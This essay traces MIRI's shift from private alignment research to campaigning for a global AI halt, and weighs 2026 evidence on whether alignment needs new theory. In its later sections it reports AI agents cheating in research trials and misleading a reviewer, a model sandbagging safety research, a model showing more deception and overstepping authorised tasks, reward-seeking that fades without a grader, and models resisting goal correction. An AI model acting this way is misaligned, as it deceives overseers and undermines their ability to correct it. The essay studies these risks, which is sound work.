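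Readers on LessWrong disagreed about MIRI's policy of keeping its research private by default. One, who knew the same problem from biosecurity, confirmed that it is a burden to keep what you think about separate from what you discuss. Another was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited ambitions and didn't want to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. A third used one of Soares's own rocketry examples against the policy, arguing that if NASA has three independent teams write the same program, safety research needs several independent teams too, and that these teams can combine their strengths only if they eventually compare results.

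Secrecy also fits badly with Beth's demand for designs that other people can prove wrong. Colleagues inside MIRI could still check one another's ideas this way, but outsiders could not, and donors had to trust that MIRI's arguments were good. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to judge the research mostly by abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations.

### "Largely failed"

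MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. By the end of 2019 it had added eight and expected its research team to reach 20 within a few months. It reported steady progress on the new research at the time, but was disappointed with the concrete results.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left before someone built an artificial general intelligence. Soares was unsure whether they had done the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to new experiments.

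The work that had failed was separate from agent foundations. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a framework for describing an agent without deciding beforehand where the agent ends and the world begins. MIRI counted it among its most interesting public work of that year.

The failure shows how little Beth's diagnosis helps with choosing what to do, but it doesn't refute the diagnosis. A field can lack a theory that one group fails to find, and Beth never promises that a given line of research will succeed. MIRI had the conviction, the staff and enough money to spend about $7.4 million in 2020, but after about three years its leaders no longer believed in their approach. Because they had published so little of it, other researchers couldn't work out which of Soares's three explanations was right. They couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong, and if so how, or whether MIRI had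 merely carried it out badly and somebody else could try again.

### From research to warning

By its own account, MIRI began "a major pivot to chasing what scraps of hope remained" in 2020 and spent the next two years looking for better plans, debating other alignment researchers and writing up its views. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and communications ahead of research.

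Bourgon gave two reasons. First, MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Second, politicians and the public had responded to warnings about extinction much more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of nothing better.

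In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that arguments about the danger of AI spread among scientists only after the people making them had stopped talking nonsense, and that campaigning before then would have done little good. MIRI's new strategy is consistent with this view if MIRI understands the danger well enough to warn people, even though it doesn't understand the solution. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, saying that MIRI's comparative advantage was still research and that regulators and AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

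A reader feared that the campaign relied too heavily on the claim that alignment is hard, and that if researchers soon made progress, or seemed to, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed for any other warning. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it turns out to be wrong. A MIRI employee agreed.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for agreements between governments to stop frontier AI development for "a very long time". Its communications strategy, published in May, gave its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down such development worldwide. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the whole Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected that kind of work to produce significant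 results in time. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding.

### What the extra time is for

Supporters of the research soon pointed out a gap in MIRI's new strategy. In the analogy, Beth wants people to work out how to aim a rocket before they launch it. If governments paused AI development, somebody would still have to do the equivalent research for AI, and MIRI had just parted with the people who had been doing it. One commenter asked why an institute that wanted a pause wouldn't fund research on the problems the pause was meant to give people time to solve. Another saw little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that year.

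A MIRI employee answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee personally thought the research did more good than harm. One critic of the decision drafted an open letter against it, but changed their mind after talking to the team, concluding that the researchers would do better in an organisation that believed in their work.

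The objection applies mainly to a pause of a year or two, because the very long halt MIRI wanted would leave time to start the research again. Soares also doubts that officials could tell when it had become safe to resume, because they can't easily check whether alignment is solved. He thinks one advantage of enhancing human intelligence instead is that success is easier to recognise.

Other readers thought that MIRI had given up on theory too soon. One argued that only 10 or 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. In this reader's view, a field can look hopeless until someone finds the right concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. The problem looked intractable until Einstein dropped absolute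 rest in 1905.

The reader uses the history of physics against MIRI, which had relied on it. The example shows that slow progress is weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved for decades. But nobody in 1890 could have predicted when an Einstein would appear, so the example doesn't help a group that believes it has about nine years. The reader's advice to fund more people with different assumptions still holds, and it suits a subject in which MIRI's best guess had failed.

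### A Saturn V with everyone on board

In 2024, Mowshowitz quoted a new version of the Moon comparison in his weekly newsletter. The speaker compares building an artificial general intelligence with building a Saturn V, and an addition in brackets puts every human on board. People ask why the astronauts wouldn't simply land on the Moon and come home. The speaker answers that the builders don't know what they are doing, and that astronauts die when such people send them to the Moon. Telephones and electricity could be expected to turn out reasonably well without a plan, but superintelligence could not, so its builders have to show how they will hit the Moon in particular. (How well the Moon's size in the sky stands for the difficulty of the target is a separate question.)

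In the original dialogue, Beth never asks anyone to stop launching, and she wants Alfonso to sketch a trajectory only so that they can find out what is wrong with it. In the new version, the sketch is a condition of launch because the rocket carries passengers. If a failure would kill everybody and nobody has a reliable plan, there is a strong case for waiting, whether or not the missing plan involves a theory of agents.

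The argument for halting AI development doesn't depend on MIRI's research, and the failure of that research slightly strengthens it by leaving one fewer plan for alignment. But the argument does depend on what counts as knowing what you are doing. Engineers had good reason to trust the F-1 rocket engine after thousands of tests, though nobody could fully explain its stability, and an AI developer might claim to know what they are doing in the same sense. To reject that claim, supporters of a halt have to show that tests on AI systems are less informative than tests on engines.

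MIRI's *The Problem*, its general case for halting AI development, contains an argument of this kind. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics when an opponent gets in its way but keeps trying to win. MIRI expects any AI that can complete long and difficult tasks to be similarly persistent. Such a system would treat an attempt to change its goal as another obstacle, so people might lose the ability to correct it just when its mistakes became dangerous. Beth never gives a reason for the steering fins to stop working, and this would be one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't intervene aggressively soon. They still expect that people could in principle build AI without these defects, but only as a long-term hope.

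Stockfish is persistent because programmers built it only to win. It is good evidence that a capable system can be relentless, but weaker evidence that a trained system that handles many kinds of tasks must be, since people also finish long projects and most of them can be persuaded to abandon one.

### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

When it asked for donations in December 2025, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. This simplifies its history, because Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the institute to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly on building communities. By 2025 it had a communications team and a governance team, and did only a little alignment research in-house. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research, mostly into how governments could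 enforce a halt.

Donors responded well to the new purpose. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million including matched gifts, just over half its target but the best result in the institute's history. Further donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

Spaceflight remained part of the message in a video by the animation channel Rational Animations, inspired by the space-probe chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions the video in a June round-up, alongside a sample treaty for a global halt and a newspaper article calling on the United States to lead one. The treaty's drafters had compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

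### Steam engines, turbojets and Apollo

People who expect engineering to come before theory have historical comparisons of their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, offered several in December 2017, when he led AI research at Facebook. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, had just compared machine learning to alchemy in a prize lecture, arguing that its practitioners didn't understand why their methods worked. LeCun answered that inventions usually come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

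LeCun was right about steam, but the engines' safety record is less encouraging. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded and more than 1,100 people died. Carnot had published his theory of heat engines four decades earlier, but it didn't help because it explains how much work an engine can get from heat, not when a boiler will burst. Inspections and better construction standards eventually made boilers safe. LeCun's example therefore supports engineering over theory as a source of safety, but it also shows that many people can die while engineers are learning.

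In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had just left his post as a head of alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they first needed some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed, and that decades of patient refinement made them safe afterwards.

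LeCun's turbojet is a poor example of invention before theory. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, worked out on paper that a jet engine could drive an aircraft, and patented the idea in 1930, seven years before he ran one. He could do so because thermodynamics was by then about a century old. LeCun's other point, that safety came from refinement, is better, but refining the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, involved learning from fatal crashes. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Engineers then put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin until the metal tore, which showed that the cause was fatigue. They could do this because they weren't on the aircraft that failed. According to the Saturn V argument, AI developers will not have that advantage.

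LeCun's claim that the work is premature has also become harder to defend. By June 2026, an OpenAI model had solved a well-known problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve. A proof doesn't test a cat's grasp of the physical world, which is what LeCun had in mind, but it is reasonable to worry about a machine that outdoes mathematicians even if it lacks that grasp.

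In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the Moon landing differently, as one point on a scale of how hard AI safety might be. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo project and P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, to impossible. He suggested that people should spread their bets along the scale instead of picking one point, and that research can make progress by addressing the easier possibilities first and working towards the harder ones.

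Apollo is in the middle of Olah's difficulty scale because he means the real project, in which engineers already had the theory of motion and needed money, tests and several years. Beth has to make the same journey without the theory, which would put her problem much closer to P versus NP. The two problems also differ in kind, because more money and people reliably help with a project like Apollo but may do nothing for a problem that needs a new idea. The scale also leaves out how many attempts people get, and a fairly easy problem can be dangerous if the first mistake is final.

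Olah's approach doesn't rule out MIRI's conclusion. Anthropic wrote in the same year that if safety proved close to impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. In June 2026 the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that alignment research could keep up. MIRI quoted the statement and asked readers to press their representatives for an international halt.

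## What AI systems in 2025 and 2026 show about the two kinds of world

Recent AI systems provide some evidence about where alignment falls on Olah's scale from trivial to impossible. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers can make AI safe by finding and fixing faults, and the theory can come later. If it is like Beth's problem, a basic theory is missing, and people who keep fixing faults will end up with a very powerful system they can't aim.

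The two worlds would look much the same for a while, since engineers in Beth's world also build better rockets every year. But they should eventually differ on three points.

| | If engineering is enough | If a basic theory is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Methods of fixing bad behaviour improve at least as fast as the systems do | Fixes fall behind as systems become more capable |
| Goals | Systems acquire roughly the intended goal, or developers can predict the difference | Systems acquire some other goal, and nobody can say beforehand which |
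| Help from AI | Most of the remaining work has a measurable result, so AI can do much of it | Someone has to find the right question first, and skill at solving stated problems helps little |

### Whether correction keeps up

The most encouraging result for the engineers is an experiment in which AI agents did the work of alignment researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote down its method before it had any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored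 the outcome on three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

Each fault also had a test that the agents never saw. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues tried on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large still worked. They also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents cost about $4 an hour and beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

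The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The repairs were also partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

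In that experiment, a strong model corrected much weaker ones, but developers will need to correct systems at least as strong as the models that help them. So Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general capability (158 against 156). Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

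This result favours the engineering world, because a system corrected a slightly stronger one using few resources. But the two systems were only two points apart on an index, and the 65 per cent is a score on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only in work that lasts for days, and nobody can test hundreds of ideas against such faults in a weekend.

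The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 trials. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The reported results include none of the cheating methods. Opus 4.8 made the final decision about what counted as cheating, so the count leaves out any cheating it missed.

Correction can also teach a model to hide its faults. Developers often use a monitor to catch cheating during training and lower the model's score when it finds some, and the model can then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, found a way to avoid this. They let the model learn from the cheating that the monitor detects, but confine what it learns to a separate set of parameters, which they delete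 after training. This can also remove cheating that the monitor missed. It is a good example of engineers fixing a problem that an earlier fix caused, but they have shown it only with small models and simple monitors, and they note that cheating has become more sophisticated as models have become more capable.

OpenAI faced the same problem in its strongest models. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as the company's most aligned model. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall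 Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

Both sides can cite this episode. The tests caught the problem before release, and OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, so the ordinary cycle of testing and fixing seems to have worked. But the successor to OpenAI's most aligned model was worse in these respects, and the company apparently learned this only by training and testing it. The release of GPT-6.2 also doesn't show whether the engineers removed the cause of the deception or only the signs their tests could detect.

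AI can help less with correction if it deliberately underperforms on safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this. If systems hold back on safety work but not on other work, alignment will fall behind capability even when the systems are able to do both. But OpenAI did catch the underperformance, and a company that regularly measures how well its models do safety research can look for it in later models.

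### What systems learn to want

Soares predicted that a system's goal could match the developers' objective during training and differ from it elsewhere. Getting a good score could be such a goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model does something unintended that scores well, from reward-seeking, in which it works out what will score well and acts on that. A program that steers a racing boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A model that could fake the results of a software test, but refrains because a grader might notice, is reward-seeking even though it isn't hacking, and its reason for behaving well disappears when nobody is grading.

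A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims act the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They used training rather than instructions because a model might disbelieve such claims in its instructions or suspect a test.

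They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

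Fourteen coding tests had similar results. Højmark and colleagues taught the models that the grader preferred one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and that users or developers preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

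This favours Beth's world, since o3 was acquiring a goal that nobody had chosen for it, and its behaviour in training gave little sign of this. But the goal was specific and fairly obvious, rather than more or less random as Taylor expected. Carlsmith and others had written about it years earlier, and experimenters found a way to measure it without a theory of agents. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sees the same pattern more widely. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a wish to do well in training and tests.

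The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it for a course project and did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after the relevant training. One failed attempt is weak evidence against a larger study of a different model, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

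The measurement will probably also get harder. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took a contrast between grader and user as a sign that it was being tested, and then wrote its code the way the user wanted. Such behavior makes it hard to tell whether a newer model has stopped caring about the grader or has worked out what the experimenters want to see.

### Calculating what training will spread

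In a field with a basic theory, people could calculate beforehand which traits training will make more common. Several groups tried to do this in 2026, and some borrowed their mathematics from evolutionary biology. Soares had used evolution only as a warning. The biologists' tool is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

In AI training, z is how strongly an answer shows some trait, w is the reward the answer receives, and a bar means an average. The first term measures selection, in which the trait spreads if answers that show it tend to receive more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait as the model passes from one round of training to the next.

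Suppose a model begins 20 per cent of its answers with flattery, and 70 per cent of these are correct, against 45 per cent of the others. Half of all its answers are then correct. If its next answers resembled the correct ones exactly, 28 per cent would begin with flattery, though nobody had rewarded flattery. The first term gives the same increase of 8 percentage points, because the covariance of 0.04 divided by 0.5 is 0.08. Each step of real training changes a model much less, but training takes many steps.

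*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of the equation inside a neural network. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial association with correct answers indicated which way it would change, but not how far or by what route. The researchers concluded that the equation accurately accounted for the changes.

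*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a rule for forecasting. If a behaviour appears in a share π of a model's attempts, and those attempts beat the average by Ā, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight (the logarithm of its relative weight in the model's choices) by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour in 20 per cent of attempts gains twenty times as fast as one in 1 per cent. Beam's developers compared forecasts with outcomes in 318 training runs, and found that starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted the changes better than frequency alone.

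The most general attempt, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), came out on 3 December. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures on a trait. They hope it will let people test the verbal arguments that currently dominate the subject. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in only one game is reinforced only when that game comes up, while working out what the grader rewards helps in every game. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

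If the prediction holds up, it is bad news for developers, who use varied training to make models more capable, but it is more encouraging about whether people can find a theory. Like the engineers who could have measured gravity by timing a coasting ship, these researchers tested their theory on existing systems. They took the mathematics from another field and haven't needed an account of ideal agents.

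But the equations track only traits that someone has defined and measured, and knowing how common a trait is doesn't tell you what a system that has it will do in unfamiliar conditions. In May, Brown and Young (2026) wrote in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a principled understanding of that question. They ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the results in over 250 environments unlike those in training. In the same month, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the group was moving its main effort from testing current models to studying how scheming arises, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A group known for its tests now gives priority to work closer to the theory that Beth defends.

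### Proofs and questions

Perhaps AI can supply the missing theory. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved two of the best-known conjectures in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who followed both on his blog, reported that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP exactly. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's determinant grows only as a power of the matrix's size. The theorem shows that no method can achieve this for the permanent, which adds up the same products as the determinant but without minus signs. Both proofs have versions in Lean,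 a program that checks proofs mechanically.

These proofs weaken one argument for despair, which is that people might need many decades to find a missing theory. The systems also did more than combine known steps. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof contains a completely new construction. Demski and colleagues have listed the assumptions their tiling theorem needs, and an AI mathematician could look for a version that needs fewer.

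Leslie Valiant posed the VP question in the late 1970s, and Subhash Khot stated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Both gave later researchers an exact statement to prove. Beth's colleagues had only a name, "logical undiscreteness", for a difficulty they couldn't yet state precisely, and their hard part was arriving at the idea of a limit. Alignment as a whole is in a similar position. Nobody has written down a theorem whose proof would show that a powerful system will pursue its intended goal. If someone did, a proof checker could confirm that the theorem was true but not that its definitions describe real systems.

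Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to choosing the question. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score them again. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that a human researcher would pick the same proposal as the panel 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with 46 expected from guessing. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

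In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. So the systems got no better at this task in the same months that they settled decades-old conjectures. You would expect this if a missing theory were the obstacle and proving things were a separate skill. But with 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 also reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

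Baig and colleagues found only 53 per cent agreement among the researchers before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion and a filter for confidence, and to 77 per cent for pairs with a wide gap in scores. Safety researchers who haven't talked to one another hardly agree on which projects are worth doing, which also fits a field without a basic theory. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model can score well by repeating their mistakes, just as one that matched the leading physicists of 1890 would have recommended more work on the ether.

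*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar weakness. It compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued that year would count as a miss. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Models do much better when someone else has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while another agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the experimental computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025 this efficiency advantage has doubled roughly every three months. This favours the engineers if alignment consists mostly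 of problems that people can state and score. frmsaul thinks some alignment problems aren't like that, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### What researchers now expect

Experts in late 2026 disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and which of the two worlds they think we live in doesn't reliably predict their estimates. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment by trial and error, yet he told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

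The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September of more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk. MIRI's research leaders give a much higher figure, 90 per cent, if governments don't intervene.

People can forecast disaster whichever of the two worlds they believe in. Christiano's fear is about a fault in training that experimenters can already measure. It is compatible with a world in which engineering would be enough if people had longer than the three years he is talking about, as they did with aviation, which had decades to become safe.

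Chen and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic, think AI could soon do much of the practical work of correcting faults that people already know how to measure. They expect unknown or rare faults to be harder, because an agent has no score to improve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He calls today's systems "somewhat aligned" and their surprising failures broadly tolerable, because companies have learned to monitor and work on them. But he thinks people will need better techniques before AI systems begin to build large parts of their successors. Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Opus 4.8 was a small step toward AI systems doing that.
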